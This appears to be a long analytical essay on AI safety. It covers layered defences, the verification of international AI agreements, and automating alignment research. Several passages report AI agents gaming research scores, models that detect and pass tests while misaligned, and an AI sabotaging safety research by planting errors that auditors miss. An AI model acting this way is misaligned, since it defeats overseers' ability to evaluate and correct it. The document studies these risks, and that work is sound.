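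Redundant defences can be worth having even when they tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same missile-defence program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That is about a threefold improvement, but with full independence the average would have fallen below one.

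Using one model for every job removes even this partial diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how a model that writes, defends and tests the same software may introduce a flaw and then miss it both when defending and when testing. A human reviewer, a formal proof or a physical limit on what the system can reach is more likely to fail in a different way from the model.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" for the first AI systems that can do research as well as human experts. Developers would examine a model's internal workings, test its behaviour and monitor it after release. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage. Anthropic expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough for systems at that level.

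Six checks that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss only 0.07% if they were independent. If a tenth of their misses had a common cause, they would together miss about 3%. Deception alone could be such a cause, because a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well in every test.

Anthropic also acknowledges that developers who retrain after each failed check may end up selecting a model that is good at passing. Suppose the checks miss 3% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If a tenth of the models that training produces are misaligned, about one in 300 of those that pass will be. If nine-tenths are misaligned, about one in five will be. How much assurance the checks give therefore depends on how well the training works.

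Anthropic suggests testing the checks in combination. Researchers who know all the checks would deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. This directly measures how often the checks fail together, which separate tests of each check cannot do. A model that gets through would reveal a gap in the checks, but if the researchers can't get one through, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find a way that no researcher had thought of.

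## Supervised AI and the checking of international agreements

Defences have to hold against every dangerous AI system that anyone builds. An agreement to restrain development would give defenders fewer such systems to face and more time to prepare. But rivals will keep an agreement only if they can tell whether the others are keeping it. AI could do much of that checking without any authority to act on what it finds.

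### Why rivals might hold back

Seth Herd compared the race for AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. In his two-country example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

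A country that expects its rival to race will race too. If it expects restraint, its choice depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Say extinction is worth 0, a world led by the country itself is worth 1, a world led by its rival is worth r, and mutual restraint leads to something halfway between the two led worlds. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2. Restraint is better whenever r is above about 0.11, so a government would prefer rushing only if it considered life under its rival almost as bad as extinction.

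The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on both governments believing something like them. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will race regardless. Still, if each side assumes the other will cheat, that assumption may cause the race both would rather avoid.

A country gains little by pausing AI development alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American-Chinese pause might last a couple of years if it were not enforced in other countries.

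### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, drafted an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

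Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run on all 16 would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one. Someone cheating on this scale could therefore train modest models undetected, but would take years to train a large one.

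The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and penalize violators. Scher and colleagues believe this would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist. They also assumed that governments would act before AI could substantially automate AI research. After that point, controls on training are not enough, because running an existing model can be dangerous too. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests this point is close, so an agreement made now might need to cover much more than the 2025 draft.

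### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed verification scheme. Companies and governments declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. If all four hold, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale.

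A careful violator will break an agreement wherever violations are hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, they would catch such a violator only about 30% of the time.

| What to check | Methods that need little or no AI | What supervised AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and shipping records, serial numbers, spot checks | Matching millions of trade records and flagging gaps |
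| Data centres | Declarations, satellite images, power use, visits | Watching many sites for new buildings or cooling equipment |
| Training runs | Logs, power meters, repeating random parts of a run | Reading secret code and data, and reporting only a verdict |
| Deployed models | Fixed tests, signed records of which model is running | Designing new tests in response to earlier results |
| Covert sites | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Combining weak clues into a short list of suspects |

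Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, which would record and sign what each chip did. Two use separate devices that both sides have examined, one to sample the data passing between chips and the other to measure quantities such as electric power. If a company's declared work should draw 10 megawatts but its site draws 15, the company would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a training run on their own chips to see whether they get roughly the same result. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

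The layers that depend on people could start soon, but the technical ones are much less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and found that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Building security into the chips is especially difficult because states may not trust the manufacturers, and replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid that expense but have to infer from the outside what the chips are doing.

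### How capable the AI must be

The AI used to check agreements on chips and data centres can be quite ordinary. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and public statements. It estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. AI could extend such work to many more buildings and update it every week. But nobody is trying to hide these sites, and an image of a data centre's cooling tower doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

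Confidential inspection requires more AI capability. A human inspector who reads a rival's training code can't forget it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI could examine code and commands on site and issue a "simple compliance verdict". Its operators could then erase its memory. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, so even 10,000 verdicts would reveal at most 1,250 bytes, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

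*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a limited version of this. The developer's model and the auditor's tests go into a sealed area of a chip, which runs the tests and publishes a signed result. Baker and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute has tried similar technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But such seals have often failed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind, and a state that owns the building where the chips are kept has plenty of time to look for more. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small computing clusters that both parties guard, where the inspecting side supplies the machines and the inspected side controls what leaves the room.

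In 2025 they were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so the ability to read code is probably no longer the main obstacle. Their reliability is less certain, because the code may come from a government that wrote it to mislead the inspector.

Unlike most supervised systems, an AI inspector has to work for a long time without review, since a person who followed every step would learn the secrets. But it needs no authority, because it only reports and people decide what to do. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that would block forbidden work. These would give a machine the power to enforce the agreement, and whoever controlled them could shut down a rival's AI. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

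Negotiators could use AI to draft texts, compare proposals and work out how a rule would affect each side. A very simple program might also help. Each country could privately enter the most inspections it would accept and the fewest it would require of the other, and the program would show only whether a deal is possible. Either side could still enter a false number to get better terms, but neither would have to reveal its real limit first. None of this requires AI beyond what was available in 2026.

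### Sampling the declared chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every declared chip. If a fraction f of them are misused and inspectors check n at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a country's chips are misused and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. It does depend on the inspectors choosing the chips themselves, and on each check covering the chip's past activity as well as its activity that day. If a check recognizes misuse only half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks for the same chance.

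But 1% of a large stock is a lot of computing power. In the table, a hypothetical country has a million declared chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Chips misused | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 300 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3,000 |
| 100 | 4 months | 30,000 |
| 32 | 1 year | 90,000 |

An annual visit that checked 300 chips would probably detect the violation in the top row, but long after the training run had finished. The violation in the bottom row requires so many checks that only automatic ones are practical. Baker and colleagues have the less ambitious aim of overseeing the use of thousands of chips over several months. Detecting the misuse of 5,000 chips in a million takes only about 600 checks.

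More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly flagging a compliant chip, 300 checks raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, and 90,000 checks raise about 90. Inspectors therefore need a way to recheck a flagged chip before anyone makes an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary halt only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

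### Finding chips that nobody declared

Sampling cannot find a chip that is missing from the list. If a country declares a million chips and hides 20,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong. At the same assumed speed, the hidden chips could match DeepSeek-R1's training run in just over two days. Scher and colleagues likewise object to schemes that track only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if the old ones become a tiny share of the world's stock.

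Because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors could instead compare what left the factories with what owners have declared. But the records would have to be extremely accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If smuggling, resale or bad bookkeeping left 1% of those out of the records, about 40,000 chips would be unaccounted for.

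AI could help search for missing chips. Suppose it screens images of 100,000 large buildings, five of which hide a forbidden data centre. If it flags 90% of the real sites and 1% of the other buildings, it produces a list of about 1,000, nearly all of them false alarms. If a second search, through electricity and trade records, were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 14 buildings would appear on both lists, and four of them would be real sites. That is few enough for inspectors to visit, provided the host country lets them in.

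A careful violator would try to hide the building from both searches. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one way to do this, though it is not yet clear that anyone could build underwater on the scale that leading models need. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centers. Hiring one would create another group of potential informants.

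Insiders may be the best hope of finding a covert site. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 to its first Gemini models. Suppose a secret project needs 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. More capable AI would make records easier to search, but it would also weaken one of the few checks that works when the records are false.

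### Whether rivals could trust the inspector

An AI inspector is useful only if both sides trust its findings. China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a model built by the other. The inspected country might fear that the model was copying its secrets, and the other country might fear that somebody had trained it to overlook violations.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by their independence. A regulator-appointed auditor still gets a zero if it runs the audited party's own model on logs that the party supplied. This seems right, given how often different language models make the same mistakes. The paper rates a simple hand-written checking program much higher, because it shares no training with the system it checks. Such a program can still fail because of faulty data or a badly written rule, and it misses anything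 its programmers didn't think to check.

Each country could run its own inspector inside the shared cluster, and the countries could compare verdicts. They could also test each inspector by planting violations. If an inspector catches all 60 randomly chosen planted violations, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. The test would not reveal a hidden instruction to ignore any code containing a particular phrase, since only the person who added the instruction would know the phrase.

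*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A very sceptical party would still not rely on an audit at the second-highest level when the stakes were very high. The paper suggests that checking cooperation between the United States and China may require the highest level, which must hold up even if the audited party is trying to deceive the auditors. Nobody has yet shown that an AI inspector can meet that standard.

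An agreement that lets development continue when it is safe also needs somebody to judge whether a country's next system is safe. Carlsmith thinks this may require access to the developer's most valuable methods. A national regulator can usually keep a company's secrets from its competitors, but an international one would employ people from rival countries, so a government would expect its secrets to leak. AI inspectors might help, but judging a new system's safety is much harder than checking how many operations a training run used. A complete halt would be easier to verify, though probably harder to sustain.

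### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could do in three days. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to keep shrinking until even home computers needed monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may alone have equaled about two years of ordinary improvement.

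Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, in which the required computation halves every eight months. If the leaders pause and a violator with 10% of their computing power keeps improving its methods at that rate, it catches up in a little over two years. With 1%, it needs about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, since fewer people would work on it and have fewer chips for experiments. Automated research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, the violator with 1% would catch up in about 27 months.

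This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, from looking for covert projects to monitoring declared organizations. But an algorithm fits on a memory stick, and Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was working on one would be frightening in itself. He compares the problem to the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret programme.

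Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled superintelligence could concentrate far more power than inspectors would have. That may be true, but inspectors could still abuse their power, and a government could use the same system to watch scientists it disliked for other reasons.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep AI below a fixed level of capability forever, and think the world will eventually have to rely on defences instead. Both views are more consistent with an agreement to give defenders and safety researchers extra time than with MIRI's halt of several decades. The restrictions on research are the weakest part of MIRI's plan, and more capable AI inspectors would not solve that problem unless they could find the research.

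### Enforcement and the threat of sabotage

Once inspectors report a violation, someone has to respond with penalties, which could include sanctions, export controls and, in extreme cases, attacks on the violator's data centres. AI can estimate how each would work, but it cannot make a government accept the consequences of using one. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders would find the political will to act if they understood the danger, but even then they could prefer to let another country deal with it.

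Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could restrain development even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that believes a rival is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or lose control of it, would sabotage the rival's project. Countries would not try for dominance because they would expect this response.

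"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that runs from spying, through secret interference with training runs and open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres. According to the paper, cyberattacks would probably be enough in most cases. Putting a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could interfere during construction. To keep such a standoff from turning into a war, the paper recommends that countries make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

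Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But their own proposal depends on much of the information that verification would provide. A country can't deter or sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and progress from better algorithms is harder to detect than a new building.

Carlsmith says the arrangement seems "dangerously unstable", partly because it fails if a country learns to defend its projects. He does think it has the advantage of arising from ordinary rivalry, without a new institution. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this would help to conceal sabotage, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for its own engineers' error. A government that thinks it could be destroyed if it waits may attack on quite weak evidence.

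Sabotage also does little against terrorists, who may have no large data centre to attack, so the proposal relies on controls on chips and model weights to stop them. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a last resort behind an agreement than as a substitute for one, since inspections give each side a way to show that there is no reason to attack it. Carlsmith suggests that parties might build approved data centres where the others could destroy them if cooperation broke down.

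### Where coordination stood in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to control AI and notice when it is going wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

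The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a sensible forum. But the four guardrails set no limit on training and provide no way to look for undeclared chips, so the compact, as announced, would mostly help with developers who are willing to be checked.

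In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency sets up rules and reviews. Violators could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. This goes well beyond the AI Kill Switch Act's power to switch off individual systems.

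Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Some would say existing models already qualify. Inspectors can count chips and operations, but they would have to interpret a definition like this, and rival governments might interpret it differently. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

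*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. It added that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats have since won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

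AI companies might slow down together without waiting for a law, but American competition law makes this risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

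According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety methods and incident reports. A joint halt is closer to what competition law is meant to prevent, since companies that agree to delay better products may also be protecting their profits. A legal requirement to slow down would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

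## Supervised AI as a source of safety research

A slowdown is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to learn how to build stronger AI safely. Human researchers could attempt this alone, but there are few of them and they may not have many years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues for having AI do much of the work. If AI speeds up capabilities development while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, he expects disaster unless developers hold back a great deal.

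Because the plan doesn't require anyone to overpower anyone else, it appeals to people who reject pivotal acts. The supervised AI produces papers, code and experimental results, which people can inspect before relying on them. It can do this work without authority outside a laboratory's own computers.

Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the AI researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that this can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself qualify. So if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP first and use it to do the remaining work much faster. It's also possible that people can build an alignment MVP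 but would need its help to build a safe superintelligence.

At this stage, people would still help keep the research safe and its results sound. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for a later point, when they no longer do so in any meaningful way. Until then, the AI could keep working while people evaluate its results and intervene only when they find a problem. The AI would do a lot of work without review but with little authority, so the plan depends on how well people can evaluate what it produces.

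### Mathematics as the best case

Some work takes far less effort to check than to produce, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At five seconds a line, a person would need about twelve years of full-time work to read it.

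The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, because even a proof from a dishonest system would have been just as good if it had passed the same checks.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October was a more mixed case. The manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That left roughly 400 for mathematicians to check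 by hand. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors noticed within a day.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on only about 9% of them. That rate is excellent if people can recognize the successes with little effort, but close to useless if each attempt takes a week to study.

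A proof checker cannot show whether the statement proved is the one that matters. This was a small difficulty for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had long agreed on what it says and only had to check that the formal version matched. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an AI safe. Researchers might prove that small changes to a question never change a model's answer, but a model that told the same lie every time could also meet that condition.

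Carlsmith points out that the main contribution of much formal work on alignment is supposed to be expressing an intuitive idea in precise terms. No formal method can check whether the precise version captures the right idea. A deceptive AI could prove a theorem about a badly chosen definition of honesty, and a proof checker would accept it.

### Which safety research people can test

Most safety research is not mathematics. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, as in the table below.

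| Kind of research | An example from alignment | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | Making a model flatter its users less often | Run the test again |
| Empirical science | Finding out why a training method makes models deceptive | Make predictions and run more experiments |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough | Think and argue about it |

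An abstract idea still counts as empirical if it can be tested. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that other physicists could check. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating it. They have a much worse record in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Alignment has the same problem. He cites Yudkowsky's complaint that for ten years people could not decide whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right, although both were honest humans.

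Carlsmith expects that building the first automated researchers will mostly require more of the empirical work people already do. These automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work, such as debate between AIs. They could also study models' internal workings, an area where even Yudkowsky thinks people can tell whether results are good.

This order of work is sensible, but it leaves the most important judgement until last. Someone has to decide from many experimental results whether people can control a stronger system, and Carlsmith accepts that this judgement is at least partly conceptual.

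### How much research AI does unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

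Whether such an agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, a failed attempt is worthless, and the person checking always recognizes failure. Delegating then saves time on average if checking takes less than three hours multiplied by the success rate. That limit is about 2.4 hours at a success rate of 79%, 1.4 hours at 46% and 45 minutes at 25%. In safety research, a subtle mistake may take longer to find than the experiment took to run, so even a fairly reliable agent might not save time.

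Agents also need more help with longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in August than ever before, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from agents. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a new test by Epoch AI.

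AI that can't do research alone can still make researchers faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants tried to speed up a model-training program using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This measures the gain from one model to the next on a single engineering task with an obvious score, and it may not carry over to research that is harder to grade.

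### Experiments on automated alignment research

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central alignment problem, which is how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model stood in for the people and labelled training examples, sometimes wrongly. The copies had to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

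The measure of success was

(S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy under the method being tested. If W were 60% and C were 80%, for instance, a score of 0.5 would mean that the strong model reached 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on the main task, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The agents scored 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they worked many more hours and were free to invent new methods, but these advantages seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

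The results were weaker outside the original task. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another good method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In the programming task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and got the answers without using either model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing tests that agents can improve on without exploiting them.

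In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems in August. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests. An agent proposed a training method, explained it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. Each team had up to 48 hours. A method had to improve scores on three to five safety tests at once without significantly reducing the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues hid one further safety test from the agents.

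The best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains varied a lot in size. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for exploiting flawed goals, 82% for deception and 26% for flattery. The revised title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

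Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On helping with harmful requests, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. But the researchers submitted one design and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They see a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

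Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, found that people still play a pivotal role in AI-run research, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings may differ because the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were creating new benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues' agents were improving their scores on existing ones. People may be most useful in deciding what to measure, and few of the tests that matter for much stronger AI exist yet.

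The result most relevant to the larger plan comes from a small trial in which a model helped align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures. Anthropic employs some of the people behind both experiments and sells the models they tested, so outside replication would be valuable.

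### Errors that nobody notices

These experiments worked because a score showed how well each method had done. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute warn about research that has no such score. They argue that an AI could produce convincing research that leads people to release a dangerous system, even if the AI is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

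Their main reason is that training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so where people judge badly, the mistakes left will be the ones they tend to miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, and reviewers won't be looking for those. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later experiments usually expose such errors in other sciences, but in alignment they may come to light only when people deploy the system.

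Combining results is also difficult because studies, like layers of defence, can share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is not scheming but all rely on the same unproven assumption. If that assumption is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

Carlsmith replies that people can improve their judgement with help from AI. They can break a hard question into easier ones, or have one AI look for flaws in another's work. They can also study how an AI behaves on questions with known answers and estimate how far to trust it elsewhere. He adds that the first automated researchers only have to match top human experts, whose work is easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's would be.

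Bowkis and colleagues agree that such methods are the leading candidates, but note that the existing ones have no good way to combine uncertain results that share a cause of error. They seem right about this, so more papers are not necessarily better evidence. Ten studies that rely on different assumptions would be worth more than a thousand that all rely on the same one, even though AI can produce the thousand far more easily.

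### Deliberate sabotage of safety research

A misaligned AI might work well on most tasks but badly on safety research, because good safety research could expose it or lead to its replacement. It could withhold its best ideas or plant errors. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice planted errors. A human expert played the saboteur and ran AI safety experiments from scratch, corrupting some of them. Auditors received the full record of the work and could run their own experiments.

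Given one sabotaged project and one honest project, the auditors would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified what the saboteur had done in only 17% of cases. The best AI auditor, Fable 5.1, scored 73% and 32% on these two measures, even though it could not run experiments. Detection was even harder when the saboteur could choose which experiments to corrupt.

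This is a serious problem for the plan and also affects how to interpret the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the methods they reported came from it. Most cases were simple, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure is weak evidence about an AI that was. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current research agents are not good enough at locating this kind of cheating.

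Carlsmith suggests three ways to proceed. Developers could use AI that has no long-term aims, for instance by giving it short, limited tasks. Scientist AI would be a more thorough version of this. They could also look for signs of scheming and train it away. Or they could accept that an AI may be scheming and use it only for work they can check very well. He thinks this third option should frighten people and be temporary.

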